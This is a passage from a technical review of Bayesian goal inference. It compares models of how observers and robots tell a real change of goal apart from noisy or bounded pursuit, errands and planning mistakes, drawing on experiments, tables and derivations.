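The fall in β also depends on the model. Baker and colleagues write that all the models fitted best with lower values in the second experiment, but in their plots the best-fitting value falls only for M2 and M3 (from 2.5 to 1.0 for M3). It stays at 2.5 for H and at 0.5 for M1. In the conference version, they also tried 0.25, and M1's best value fell from 0.5 to 0.25, but the lower value raised M1's correlation with the retrospective ratings only from 0.58 to 0.60.

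The evidence for the change in γ is even weaker. The conference version lists the correlation for every combination of values that the researchers tried. The table below uses this report's definition of γ. These correlations were not cross-validated, so they are slightly higher than the ones above.

| γ | At the moment, β = 2 | At the moment, β = 1 | In hindsight, β = 1 | In hindsight, β = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
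| 0.15 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| 0.375 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| 1 (H) | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.91 |

Judgments made while the agent is moving hardly constrain γ. At β = 2, raising γ from 0.15 to 0.75 lowers M2's correlation with them by only 0.01. The retrospective judgments are more informative, because M2 fits them clearly worse at γ = 0.15 and somewhat worse at γ = 1. A model observer with γ = 0.75 in both experiments, who took agents to be reliable in the first and noisy in the second, would correlate with the two sets of ratings at 0.97 and 0.95. The results can therefore be explained without assuming that people changed their minds about how often agents switch goals.

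It's also doubtful that γ measures such a belief. With three goals, a γ of 0.25 gives the agent a 1 in 6 chance of changing its goal after each action, or about two changes on a 13-step path. Baker and colleagues describe this value as low and consistent with the idea that goals tend to persist, but it would be very high for someone walking across a room. At γ = 0.65, the chance is 0.43 per action, and the average goal lasts a little over two steps. Presumably, few participants would have agreed that the alien changed its goal five times while crossing the maze.

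A more cautious reading is that γ measures how quickly old evidence loses its influence on people's ratings. That influence could fade because people expect goals to change, but also because they pay more attention to the moving end of the trail or take the question "Which goal is it pursuing?" to be mainly about the latest movement. A fitted value of γ doesn't reveal which of these causes is responsible, just as a fitted β doesn't reveal how clumsy people think aliens are.

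### Whether people were inferring a switch

Baker and colleagues conclude that explaining retrospective judgments requires allowing for changing goals, and that the first experiment also supports this. The design of the mazes leaves two gaps in this inference.

None of the agents in the experiments had switched goals. The researchers chose one destination for each path and then a route to it, so the path that goes round the wall and turns to B is an inefficient path to B. If the agent has a true goal at all, that goal is B from the first step. People thought the agent probably started with some other goal, and M2's inferences matched theirs. This agreement shows that M2 is a good description of how people interpret such a path, but not that the interpretation is correct. The experiments can't show how often people notice real switches, or how often they mistake a detour for a switch.

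The other is that nobody asked participants whether a switch had occurred. They rated the goals, and in the first experiment the same rating can come from two different beliefs. Someone who rates B highest at the eleventh step may believe that the alien wanted A and changed its mind. They may instead have decided that their earlier guess was wrong, and that the alien wanted B all along but failed to notice the gap. The instructions could have encouraged the second reading, since they described each alien as moving towards a goal and didn't mention changes.

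The second experiment helps to separate them. Participants who concluded that the alien had always wanted B should have named B at the earlier points too, but on average people didn't stick to one goal. Their answers were less certain than the first group's, though, and the averages could hide disagreement. If half the participants thought the goal had changed and the other half thought the alien had taken a silly route, the average would drift towards B along the path without matching anyone's opinion. Some people may also have taken the question about the marked point to mean "Where did it seem to be going then?" and mostly ignored what came later.

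The fixed-goal model still fits badly in both experiments. But the ratings are better evidence of how people weigh old and new movements than of whether they think in terms of changes of mind. Participants in the second experiment could have settled that question by explaining their ratings.

### Watching agents that really change state

Research at Rutgers University comes closer to testing whether people can follow real changes. Pantelis, Cholewiak and colleagues built a virtual world of small moving shapes, each controlled by its own program. Each agent was always in one of four states (attacking, exploring, fleeing or gathering food) and moved between them as it collected food and met other agents. Unlike in the mazes, there was a correct answer at every moment, because the program recorded each agent's state.

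According to IGERT's *Intentions in virtual environments*, a summary by the graduate training programme in which the work began, people identified the agents' current states correctly 52% of the time, twice the rate expected from guessing among the four possibilities. This is good evidence that the movements revealed some information about the hidden states, although people were still wrong almost half the time.

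The researchers also let people make up their own categories of behaviour, and the changes of state that people perceived still correlated with the changes the program had made. This result bears more directly on goal switches than anything in the maze experiments, because it concerns the changes themselves and doesn't depend on whether the experimenters supplied the right labels. But a correlation doesn't distinguish between missing a change that happened and seeing one that didn't, and these errors matter separately when studying goal switches.

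The accuracy figure has a similar limitation. An observer could score well on the current state while noticing every change several seconds late, if the agents stayed in each state long enough. Another could report changes promptly but also often report changes that hadn't happened. Both might be right 52% of the time, but an assistant would fail in different ways depending on whose judgments it acted on.

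Pantelis and colleagues also modelled people's answers. According to IGERT, the model combined the action observed at one moment with the probability of each state given the previous state. M2's filter combines the same two kinds of information. In the full study, *Inferring the intentional states of autonomous virtual agents* (2014), the researchers fitted the model to the agents' programmed states rather than to people's answers, so they could not tune it to human judgments. The model still agreed more closely with people's answers than with the true states, and it explained people's answers better than the alternative models did. The maze experiments did not include a test of this kind.

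If the model and the participants tended to make the same mistakes, carelessness is probably not the main reason for people's errors. Some moments mislead even an observer who uses the available evidence well. An agent that crosses open ground towards another may be about to attack or may be exploring, and until it does something more distinctive, the evidence favors a wrong answer. The same problem arises at the first step after a switch in M2, where a slip can be the better explanation even when the goal has changed.

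The group also found that people were better at telling the states apart when simulated evolution had shaped the agents' behaviour than when it hadn't. Inverse planning would predict this, since evolved agents act more sensibly, so an observer who assumes agents act sensibly will be right more often.

The comparison with the mazes is limited. A and B are places, and an agent that reaches one is finished. Fleeing and exploring are ways of behaving, which may show in how an agent moves as much as in where it goes, and they often depend on what another agent is doing. When an agent starts to flee because an attacker has appeared, the observer can see the reason for the change, but M2 cannot take it into account because its γ is constant.

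### Infants expect goals to persist

Studies of infants provide evidence about what observers expect before they have had much practice. Woodward found in 1998 that six-month-olds who had watched a person reach for an object treated the reach as having a goal. They looked longer when the person's later behaviour didn't fit that goal, which developmental psychologists take as a sign of surprise. Baker and colleagues cite this result, and experiments in which infants expected a moving shape to take a direct path once an obstacle was gone, as evidence that infants expect an agent to keep pursuing the same goal when its surroundings change.

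In M2, an observer who is surprised by a new goal has a γ well below 1. If infants thought that people chose a goal afresh for every action, a reach for something else would surprise them no more than a second reach for the same thing. But the result doesn't show that γ is above zero. Longer looking fits equally well with infants recognising that the person now wants something else, regarding the new reach as a mistake, or merely noticing that something is different. The result also concerns separate reaches, while M2 and the maze experiments concern a change partway through a single movement.

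Slightly older children appear to distinguish goals from slips. In a 1995 study by Meltzoff, which Baker and colleagues cite, 18-month-olds imitated what an adult had meant to do rather than what the adult had done by accident. An observer needs this ability to tell a change of goal from an error, because both can look like a movement in the wrong direction. But the ability isn't enough on its own, since a child can ignore an adult's slip while assuming the adult's goal never changed.

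### What a direct test would need

A direct test would combine features that these studies have only separately. Some agents would change goals partway along a path, at moments known to the experimenters, as the Rutgers agents changed state. Others would make the same turn while keeping one goal, because they had stepped the wrong way or chosen a poor route, as in the mazes. Observers would report which goal the agent had, whether it had changed, and when. The experimenters could then count each observer's missed switches and false alarms instead of inferring what people believed from averaged ratings.

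Such a test could also establish whether γ reflects what people expect. Baker and colleagues estimated it from ratings but never tried to alter it. In the moving-dot experiment by Glaze and colleagues, people noticed reversals sooner when they had learned to expect them. A similar experiment on goals could show people one group of agents that often change their minds and another that rarely do, then show them the same ambiguous turn by a member of each group. If people learn from experience how often to expect goals to change, they should be quicker to see a new goal in the first group. If they just pay most attention to the latest step, they should judge both turns the same way.

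## Telling a new goal from noisy pursuit of the old one

If an agent that has been heading for A starts stepping towards B and continues for long enough, a change of goal becomes a more likely explanation than a series of mistakes, as in the seven-step example. The number of steps this takes depends on how often the observer expects goals to change and how reliably the observer thinks the agent pursues its goal.

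### How long a deviation has to last

Let h be the chance, after each action, that the agent moves to the other goal. With two equally likely goals, h is half of γ. The agent now takes k steps in a row towards B, each of them L times more probable if its goal is B than if its goal is A. Two histories compete:

- The agent switched just before the first of these steps and then kept B. The switch has probability h, and keeping B for the other k − 1 steps has probability (1 − h)ᵏ⁻¹.
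- The agent kept A throughout, with probability (1 − h)ᵏ, and stepped the wrong way k times.

Dividing the first by the second, and multiplying by L for each step, gives the odds in favour of the switch:

odds = h/(1 − h) · Lᵏ

With h = 0.1, the first factor is 1/9, so Lᵏ has to exceed 9 for the switch to be the more probable history. If L = 4, the odds of a switch are 4/9 after one step and 16/9 after two, so two steps are enough. If L = 1.5, the odds are only 0.84 after five steps and reach 1.27 after the sixth. The table shows how many steps are needed.

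| Likelihood ratio of each step | h = 0.1 | h = 0.01 | h = 0.001 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 | 6 | 12 | 18 |
| 2.7 (the corridor with β = 0.5) | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| 55 (the corridor with β = 2) | 1 | 2 | 2 |

An observer who thinks the agent is noisy needs to see a longer deviation before favoring a new goal. In the corridor, where L = exp(2β), the odds of a switch pass 1 when the deviation's length k exceeds ln((1 − h)/h) / (2β), so halving β doubles the required length. The numerator is also the upper limit that Glaze and colleagues derived for the log odds an observer can carry from one step to the next.

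An observer has to wait longer with a noisy agent to avoid false alarms. If agents can only step towards A or towards B, an agent with L = 1.5 steps the wrong way 40% of the time, so two given steps are both wrong 16% of the time. An agent with L = 4 steps the wrong way 20% of the time, and two given steps are both wrong 4% of the time. An observer who applied the two-step rule to both agents would often announce a new goal for the noisier one when its goal had not changed.

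The formula compares only two histories, whereas the filter adds up all of them, including those in which the agent slipped once or twice and switched later in the run. This makes little difference when each step is strong evidence, and at L = 4 the filter also needs two steps. But at L = 1.5 and h = 0.1, an observer who started out certain of A would rate B the more probable current goal after four steps, while a switch at the start of the run becomes more probable than no switch only after six. With a noisy agent, the observer can therefore have good reason to think that the goal is now B and still have little idea when it changed.

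### Why noise and switching are easy to confuse

The calculation so far assumes that the observer knows both h and L, but in practice the observer may have to estimate them from the same movements. A turn becomes more probable if β is lower, because the agent makes more mistakes, or if γ is higher, because the agent switches goals more often. On a short path, either change can explain the turn. The fixed-goal model has no γ, so it needed a lower β than M2 to fit the ratings that Baker and colleagues collected.

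Suppose one agent keeps a single goal but steps towards it only 70% of the time. Another steps towards its current goal 95% of the time but has a 10% chance of switching goals after each step. Each agent is equally likely to start with either goal. The table gives the probability that each agent takes each of three paths.

| Path | Noisy agent, one goal | Reliable agent that switches |
| --- | --- | --- |
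| A A A B | 0.061 | 0.051 |
| A A A A A A A B B B | 0.0011 | 0.0146 |
| A A B A A B A A B A | 0.0011 | 0.00004 |

The four-step path barely distinguishes the agents. The two longer paths distinguish them better, although each contains seven steps towards A and three towards B. The path with the steps towards B together at the end is about 13 times more probable for the agent that switches, while the path with those steps scattered is about 30 times more probable for the noisy agent. Both paths are equally probable for the noisy agent because it has one goal, so only the number of wrong steps matters. The order also matters for the agent that switches, because one switch can explain a sustained run towards B, but scattered steps require several separate slips or switches to B and back.

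Research on learning from rewards has studied a similar problem in more detail. Piray and Daw (2021), in *A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity*, consider a learner who is tracking the value of a reward that drifts over time and who sees that value only through noise. They call the drift volatility and the noise stochasticity. The best learning rate, which is how far the learner should move its estimate towards the latest reward, is

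(w + v) / (w + v + s)

where w is the learner's uncertainty about the value, v the volatility and s the stochasticity. A surprising reward is good evidence about the present value if values change quickly, and poor evidence if rewards are noisy. The learner therefore has to know which kind of variation it is seeing, even though both make the rewards more variable. The clue is in the order of the rewards. Drift makes neighbouring rewards more alike, because the value stays near its new level after it moves. Noise makes them less alike. The sustained run and the scattered errors differ in the same way.

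Piray and Daw then removed one part of their model at a time. Without the part that estimates stochasticity, the model attributed noise to volatility, so it learned faster when rewards became noisier, which is the reverse of what it should do. Without the part that estimates volatility, it attributed change to noise and learned more slowly when the value was changing more. Similarly, an observer inferring an agent's goals would mistake slips for switches if they didn't allow for slips, and switches for slips if they didn't allow for switches.

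Some evidence suggests that animals distinguish real change from noise. In experiments by Hall and Pearce, rats learned that a tone predicted a moderate shock. Some then heard the tone a few times without a shock, and these rats learned faster when the shock later became stronger. In other experiments, animals that received a reward after only half the signals took longer to stop responding once the rewards ended than animals that had received one every time. The full model reproduces both results because it treats a sudden exception after a stable period as a sign of change and regular exceptions as noise. This doesn't establish that animals make the same calculation, and neither set of experiments was about goals.

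Piray and Daw recommend varying both volatility and stochasticity in one experiment, because researchers who vary only volatility can mistake a problem with judging noise for a problem with detecting change. *Dissociating volatility and stochasticity reveals transdiagnostic computational signatures of psychopathology* uses such a design. People move a bucket to catch coins dropped by an invisible bird, in four blocks that cover every combination of low or high volatility and low or high stochasticity. A version for goals would need agents that vary in the same way in how often they switch goals and how noisily they pursue them.

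### Robots that lower their confidence in a prediction

In robotics, an early response to this problem was to let β vary while the robot watched. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) considers a small drone that must fly across a room without hitting a person walking there. The drone predicted the person's path with the softmax rule, assuming she was walking directly to a known place. If she stepped around a coffee spill that the drone couldn't see, a prediction with a high β would give high probability to the wrong path.

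They therefore reinterpreted β as the robot's confidence in its model. The robot maintains a belief over about ten possible values of β and updates it by Bayes' rule after each movement. Direct steps towards the expected goal raise the estimate of β, and steps that are unlikely under the model lower it. When β is low, the predicted positions spread out over the room and the robot leaves more space. Between observations, the belief drifts back towards an even spread over the possible values, which reduces the weight of older movements, as M2's filter does for goals.

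Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to a simulated drone. They compared the adaptive version with drones that kept β at 0.05 or at 10:

- When people walked straight to a known goal, all three versions did about equally well.
- When people had to avoid the spill, the adaptive drone almost always kept a safe distance, came less close than the other two and arrived sooner.
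- When people visited two known goals and then walked back to the start, which the drone did not have on its list, the adaptive drone was several seconds faster, but all three versions came about equally close to the person.

The paper concludes that the method made flight both safer and more efficient in the last two settings, but with the unlisted goal the results show only a gain in speed. The walks were also recorded in advance, so the walkers could not react to the drone.

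A low β indicates that the robot's prediction is unreliable but not why. The person could be clumsy, avoiding something, or pursuing a new goal. A drone that only has to stay out of her way doesn't need to distinguish these causes. An assistant fetching things for her does, because it should keep helping with the old goal if she has merely stumbled, and stop if she now wants something else.

Fisac and colleagues also describe a version that maintains a joint belief over β and a list of possible goals, and they briefly note that the goal could also be a hidden state that changes. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) applies the idea of confidence to a robot arm that uses demonstrations and physical pushes to learn what a person wants. It points out that a robot can track which of its hypotheses is most probable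 without checking whether any of them is right. The arm therefore estimates how well its best hypothesis explains the person's input and learns less from input that no hypothesis explains. This protects it when the true goal is missing from the hypothesis set, but again doesn't distinguish a missing goal from an erratic person.

### Estimating the goal and β together

Yin, Lu and Mou (2025), in *Trajectory Prediction via Bayesian Intention Inference under Unknown Goals and Kinematics*, combine a goal that can switch with a β that the observer has to estimate. They had in mind targets such as an unfamiliar drone, which doesn't cooperate with the observer and whose habits of movement are unknown. (They write α for β.)

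In this version of the softmax rule, the probability of a step is proportional to exp(−β · detour). If the agent moves from x to x′ while its goal is g, the detour is the cost of that move, plus the minimum cost of getting from x′ to g, minus the minimum cost of getting from x to g. The detour is zero for a step along a minimum-cost path.

For each candidate goal, the observer stores the probability that it is the current goal, together with a separate belief about β. Each new movement leads to the following calculations:

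1. The observer allows for a switch, as in M2's filter. A transition matrix gives the probability of moving from each goal to each of the others.
2. It carries the beliefs about β across. If the goal is now B, the target may have had B already or may have just come from A, so the new belief about β under B is a mixture of the old beliefs, weighted by how probable each origin is.
3. It computes how probable the movement is under each goal. Since β is unknown, it averages over all values of β, giving more weight to those it currently considers more probable. The result is the marginal likelihood.
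4. It multiplies the probability of each goal by that marginal likelihood and rescales the results to add up to 1.
5. Under each goal, it raises the probability of the values of β that predicted the movement well and lowers the others.

The last two updates depend on each other, because how strongly a step supports a goal depends on how reliable the target seems, and how reliable it seems depends on the goal. In a simplified example, the target is either reliable, stepping towards its goal 95% of the time, or noisy, doing so 70% of the time, and both are equally probable at first. There are two goals and h = 0.1. The last column is for an observer who also estimates the target's reliability but assumes its goal never changes.

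| Movements so far | Joint estimate: goal is B | Joint estimate: target is reliable | Fixed goal: target is reliable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Five steps towards A | 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| … then one towards B | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| … two towards B | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.11 |
| … three towards B | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.02 |

The first step towards B makes both observers doubt the target's reliability. As the target keeps moving towards B, the joint estimate of its reliability recovers, because a reliable target with a new goal would move this way. The observer who assumes a fixed goal counts each step as another mistake, and after three steps is almost certain that the target is noisy. If the target had gone back towards A after the first step, the joint estimate of its reliability would have fallen to 0.50, and the probability of B to 0.14.

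Yin and colleagues tested four versions on 500 simulated paths across a grid with obstacles and 45 possible goals. The target changed its goal every 30 to 100 steps and drew a new β between 0.1 and 30 each time. Versions that did not estimate β used a fixed value of 4. The table gives the average probability assigned to the true goal, the share of predictions over the next 20 steps in which the target was in the most probable cell, and the negative log-likelihood (lower is better).

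| Version | True goal | Accuracy | Negative log-likelihood |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed goal, fixed β | 0.17 | 0.33 | 10.74 |
| Fixed goal, estimated β | 0.16 | 0.34 | 8.72 |
| Switching goal, fixed β | 0.31 | 0.55 | 3.85 |
| Switching goal, estimated β | 0.34 | 0.61 | 3.62 |

Most of the improvement came from allowing the goal to switch. Estimating β with a fixed goal did not improve the inferred goal, because that version treated switches as noise, like the fixed-goal observer in the reduced example. It did make wrong predictions less confident, which would explain the better log-likelihood. Once the goal could switch, estimating β brought smaller but statistically significant gains in the first two measures (p = 0.04 for the probability of the true goal), while the gain in log-likelihood was not significant.

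The size of these smaller gains depends on the fixed value used for comparison. About 87% of the range from 0.1 to 30 is above 4, so the version with a fixed β usually treated the target as noisier than it was. A better-chosen fixed value might have narrowed the gap. In a separate trial that overestimated β, with a true value of 2 and a fixed value of 8, the inferred goal swung widely from one step to the next, while the joint estimate remained steady. The odds formula predicts this, because an observer who overrates the agent's reliability treats every stray step as strong evidence.

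The simulated targets moved by the same softmax rule that the observer used to interpret them, so the comparison shows how well the method recovers a switch when its assumptions hold. Yin and colleagues also ran eight trials with a real drone and a four-legged robot whose goals a person changed along the way, and the inferred goal followed the changes. Their test on recordings of pedestrians measured errors in predicted positions and didn't compare versions with and without switching, so it provides little evidence about whether the method can distinguish a person's new goal from noisy pursuit of the old one.

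The method also takes the transition matrix as given, although it estimates β, so an observer who sets the chance of a switch too low will still blame some switches on noise. Radillo, Veliz-Cuba and colleagues (2016) do the reverse in *Evidence accumulation and change rate inference in dynamic environments*, estimating the rate of change while treating the noise as known. They observe that learning the rate matters most when single observations are noisy, which is also when an observer is most likely to confuse a switch with noise.

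*Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) avoids the problem by assuming that people act rationally, make no mistakes and keep the same task throughout. It lists goal changes as future work.

### Why behaviour alone cannot settle the question

All these methods assume that the agent acts more or less sensibly. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that no amount of observation could justify this assumption. They divide an agent into a reward function, which describes what it wants, and a planner, which turns any reward function into behaviour and contains all the agent's biases and errors. The observer sees only the behaviour and has to infer both.

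The first theorem in "Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" states that any behaviour is compatible with any reward function. The one-line proof pairs the reward function with a planner that ignores it and always produces that behaviour. Watching the agent for longer doesn't help identify its reward function, because the theorem holds even if the observer can already predict what the agent will do in every situation.

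The woman in the corridor who walks west and then turns east could therefore have changed her goal, or she could have wanted door A throughout and had a planner that failed exactly when she turned. There are also stranger explanations. She could have wanted nothing and simply moved this way. She could have valued each step for its own sake as she took it, in which case she never made a mistake. Or she could have hated every step and had a planner that always picks the worst option.

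Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the usual remedy, preferring simpler explanations, doesn't rule these out. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. A few simple operations turn any explanation of the behaviour into one of the three strange ones, so these are always among the shortest. A sensible explanation must also specify which actions were errors and how large each error was. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but don't prove, that this makes it longer, citing the variety of human biases and disagreements about what is rational. All these results depend on the programming language, since a contrived one could give the sensible explanation the shortest description.

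One part of their argument doesn't depend on the conjecture. An agent that wants something and plans well will behave identically to one that wants the opposite and plans equally badly, and the programs that describe them are about the same length. Under the softmax rule, the behaviour is identical because exp(β · Q) doesn't change when β and Q both change sign. In the corridor, an agent that wants door A and has β = 2 takes each step with the same probability as an agent that wants door B and has β = −2, so the likelihood ratio between them is 1 however long the observer watches. Yin and colleagues rule out the second agent with a prior that allows only positive values of β, and the other models of goal inference covered so far also assume that β isn't negative.

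People infer each other's goals all the time, and they often agree about what someone wants and when that person is being irrational. Since the theorem applies to people as well, they must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and suggest looking for the smallest set that would let a machine infer the rest from data.

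Inverse planning already makes strong assumptions of this kind. It considers only a short list of goals and describes every possible planner with one number, β. Under these assumptions, the sustained run and the scattered errors have different probabilities, so enough data will distinguish a switch from noise. The comparisons in this section therefore still hold despite the objection, but the conclusion that the agent has probably switched depends on the agent acting roughly sensibly and its goal being on the list.

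An observer can ask the agent what its goal is, but the answer is also behaviour, and the observer has to assume something about how it relates to what the agent wants. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's reports of their own values change with something as minor as the order of the questions. That is a reason to treat an answer as evidence with its own error rate, but not to ignore it, since most people asked which door they want will name the right one.

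A more practical weakness is that the softmax rule treats each mistake as independent of the last, which is the only reason a sustained run of them counts so heavily in favour of a switch. Someone who has mixed up the two doors will walk steadily towards the wrong one, and the odds formula will treat this single mistake as a change of goal.

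## Errands, planning mistakes and false beliefs that resemble a change of goal

Someone might walk steadily one way and then turn back without having changed her final goal. She may have mixed up two doors, or had an errand to run first. She may have set off without thinking the route through, and found that she needed something she had walked past. Or she may have believed that her destination was in the other direction. Each of these explanations accounts for the whole run of steps with one fact, so it can compete with a goal switch in a way that random slips can't.

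### Errands and the subgoal model

The woman who posts a letter and then hurries on has had the same final destination all along. In the subgoal model, M3, a goal can include an intermediate target that the agent visits before its final destination. The model's extra parameter, κ, is the prior probability that the goal includes such a target. When κ = 0, M3 becomes the fixed-goal model. In their first two experiments, Baker and colleagues limited M3 to one subgoal, which could be any square in the maze.

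This freedom creates a risk of overfitting, because an observer who assumes enough stops can explain any path perfectly. Someone who strays a little from the direct route home from work might have wanted to visit the market one day and the post office the next, or might have had no errand on either day. Bayesian inference limits the risk because a goal with a particular stop has a lower prior probability than a goal without one.

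In the corridor from the earlier examples, suppose the observer knows that the woman is going to door B at the east end, κ is 0.5, and a stop is equally likely at any of the eleven squares. A stop at one particular square has a prior probability of 0.5/11, or about 0.045, compared with 0.5 for no stop. The woman starts in the middle, walks west for a few steps, then turns and walks to door B. Each step west is exp(2β) times as probable if she has an errand at the turning point as it is if she is simply going to door B. The table gives the odds in favour of that errand.

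| Steps west before turning | β = 0.5 | β = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.25 | 5.0 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 271 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 14,800 |

An errand becomes the better explanation after a detour of three squares if the observer thinks the agent is noisy, and after a detour of one square if the observer thinks the agent is reliable.

If she walks straight to door B, she is less likely to have had an errand. Six of the eleven possible stops are on her route, so an errand to any of them would produce the same path, but the other five would have taken her west first. At β = 2, the observer's probability that she had any errand falls from 0.5 to about 0.35, without a separate rule against unnecessary subgoals.

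Repeated trips are much stronger evidence. If she has the same goal each time, the low prior probability of that particular stop counts only once, while every detour adds evidence. At β = 0.5, one two-step detour gives odds of 0.67, and a second trip with the same detour raises them to 5.0. If she starts the second trip one square further east and still walks back to the same turning point, the odds rise to 13 instead. The psychologist Fritz Heider called this cue equifinality. Someone who reaches the same result from different starting conditions probably intends it.

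### Predicting the next trip

To test whether people reason this way, Baker and colleagues asked 23 people from MIT's volunteer pool to predict where an agent would go next. Participants watched an alien walk to an orange triangle, the only marked goal in the maze. They then saw two paths that the same alien might take from a different starting point, one direct and one through a possible subgoal, and rated which was more likely on a nine-point scale. They made this rating after each of four walks, with the earlier walks still on the screen. Then a new alien in a different colour appeared, and the researchers told participants not to apply what they had learned about the last one.

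The eight conditions varied in whether the walk was direct or indirect, whether the maze had a wall, and whether the possible subgoal was near the triangle or further away, which made visiting it a longer detour.

People expected the alien to make the detour again if its earlier walks had been indirect. Their confidence grew with each walk and was higher when the detour was long. If the alien had gone round a wall by the shortest route, they expected it to walk directly to the triangle in future. They were even less inclined to infer a subgoal when there was no wall and the direct walks shared no midpoint.

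M3 reproduced these patterns closely, with a cross-validated correlation of 0.96. The switching-goal model (M2) and the last-step heuristic (H) each reached 0.54, while the fixed-goal model (M1) had a correlation of −0.03. M1 did badly because it always predicted the direct path, whatever the alien had done before.

M3 fitted best at β = 5 and κ = 0.6, but it did very well at any κ up to 0.95. In the corridor with β = 5, taking a single step away from door B favours an errand by a factor of about 22,000, while raising κ from 0.5 to 0.95 multiplies the prior odds by only 19. The experiment therefore shows that people allow for errands, but it hardly constrains how common they think errands are.

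### Why the switching-goal model fails on a regular errand

M2 can explain a single errand as a change of goal, in which the alien first wanted to reach the stop and then decided to go to the triangle. But it predicts the next trip badly, because θ, its estimate of how often the agent draws each goal, contains no information about their order.

Suppose an alien has visited square S and then the triangle on each of four trips. An observer using M2 might conclude that the alien draws these two goals equally often, and so give only a 0.5 probability that it will head for S first on its fifth trip. The observer would also think the alien may set off for the triangle and turn back to S halfway, which it has never done. M3 instead predicts that the alien will visit S and then walk to the triangle.

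Baker and colleagues describe M2 and H as too flexible for this task. Both models treat a stable errand as arbitrary switching, so they predict more arbitrary switching. Neither model makes such predictions in its original form, so the researchers had to extend both before including them in the comparison.

### Choosing between an errand and a switch

M2 matched people's judgments best in the first two experiments, and M3 did in the third. Baker and colleagues suggest that people infer what kind of goal an agent has as well as which goal. An ideal observer could do this by comparing the probability of all the paths seen so far under each model, averaged over the goals that the model allows. The logarithm of this probability is the log marginal likelihood. A model that allows many goals spreads its probability over more possible paths, so extra flexibility lowers this value unless it is needed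 to explain the observed paths.

| Model | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| M1, fixed goal | −773.6 | −1118.5 | −457.2 |
| M2, switching goal | −641.9 | −832.4 | −294.3 |
| M3, subgoal | −651.6 | −860.1 | −236.5 |
| H, last step only | −778.5 | −1068.1 | −391.5 |

Values closer to zero are better. In each experiment, the model with the best value also correlated most highly with people's ratings. In the first experiment, M2 leads M3 by 9.7. If these are natural logarithms, the paths are about 16,000 times more probable under M2, and an observer with no initial preference would become almost certain that these agents switch goals. In the third experiment, M3 leads by 57.8, which is overwhelming evidence for errands.

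These totals combine many paths. M2's lead in the first experiment averages a factor of only about 1.1 for each of the 99 animations, and M3's lead in the third experiment averages a factor of about 6 for each of the 32 walks. An observer who sees one path with a turn in it therefore often has little reason to infer a switch rather than an errand, and can learn much more by watching the same agent make several trips.

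In all three experiments, the model with the best marginal likelihood also matched people's judgments best, which gives some support to the idea that people choose a suitable kind of goal. The rest of the ranking matches people's judgments less well. In the second experiment, M3 has a far better marginal likelihood than H, but H matched people's ratings much more closely. A stronger test would show different people different mixtures of paths and check whether they then interpret the same turn differently.

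### Agents that plan only a few steps ahead

An agent with no errand may still have to double back because it planned badly. The models so far calculate the cost of reaching each goal from every position and add noise only when the agent chooses an action. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, instead model an agent whose planning is itself limited. It works as follows:

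1. The agent draws a search budget, which is the number of states it will examine before it acts. The average in their main tests was 38, and very long searches are improbable.
2. It searches forward from its current state with a noisy version of A*, a standard route-finding algorithm. For each state it could examine next, it adds the cost of getting there to a rough estimate of the remaining distance. If the sum is f, it picks that state with probability proportional to exp(−f/T), where T is the search noise. (They write γ for T.)
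3. When it finds the goal or runs out of budget, it adopts the path to the last state it picked, even if that path stops short of the goal.
4. It follows this partial plan until the plan ends or something unexpected happens, and then searches again.

An agent's rough estimate of the distance to its goal is a common source of mistakes. In one test environment, an agent has to collect one of three gems in a maze with locked doors, and each key opens only one door. The agent estimates the distance to a gem by counting squares and ignoring doors. If it searches only briefly, it can therefore head towards a gem before it has collected all the keys it needs.

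Zhi-Xuan and colleagues developed Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS) to infer the goal of such an agent. SIPS is a particle filter, which represents belief by a limited number of weighted guesses, each consisting of a goal and a partial plan for reaching it. When the agent moves, SIPS extends any plan that has run out by simulating another short search, then gives more weight to the guesses that predicted the movement. Periodically, it drops the weakest guesses and copies the strong ones. It can also bring back a goal it had dropped, or return to the point where a guess departed from the agent's path and plan again from there.

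SIPS only has to plan as far ahead as the agent does, so it doesn't work out a complete route to every goal in advance. In its model, as in M1, the agent has one constant goal. When SIPS changes its estimate from one gem to another, it is revising its estimate of what the agent has wanted from the beginning.

### A case of backtracking

In one example, the agent wants the blue gem, which is behind two doors. At first, SIPS gives none of the three gems a clearly higher probability than the others. The agent picks up a key that it wouldn't need for the red gem, and yellow becomes the most probable goal. The agent then ignores a second key and unlocks a door, which makes yellow still more probable. At about step 17 it goes back for the second key, and blue becomes the most probable goal.

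The softmax observer, which assumes a fixed goal and noisy actions, still gives the yellow gem a high probability after the agent has turned back. In its model, an agent that wants the blue gem makes a separate mistake with each step past the second key. If the agent plans only a few steps ahead, one short search can explain all those steps, and the next search can explain all the steps back. A goal switch has the same advantage, since it explains many steps with one event instead of a series of separate mistakes.

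In a small pilot study, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also asked people (eight according to the main text, five according to the supplement) to judge the agent's goal every six steps. On this path, the average judgments correlated with SIPS at 0.99 and with the softmax observer at 0.80. Over ten paths, six of which contained mistakes or failures, the correlations were 0.89 and 0.51.

None of the models compared allowed the goal to change. M2 would probably also favour yellow at first and then blue, by assuming that the agent had changed its mind. As in the maze experiments, asking about an earlier step would distinguish bad planning from a change of goal better than asking about the current goal, because an agent that planned badly already wanted the blue gem when it walked past the second key.

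### How accurately the method finds the goal

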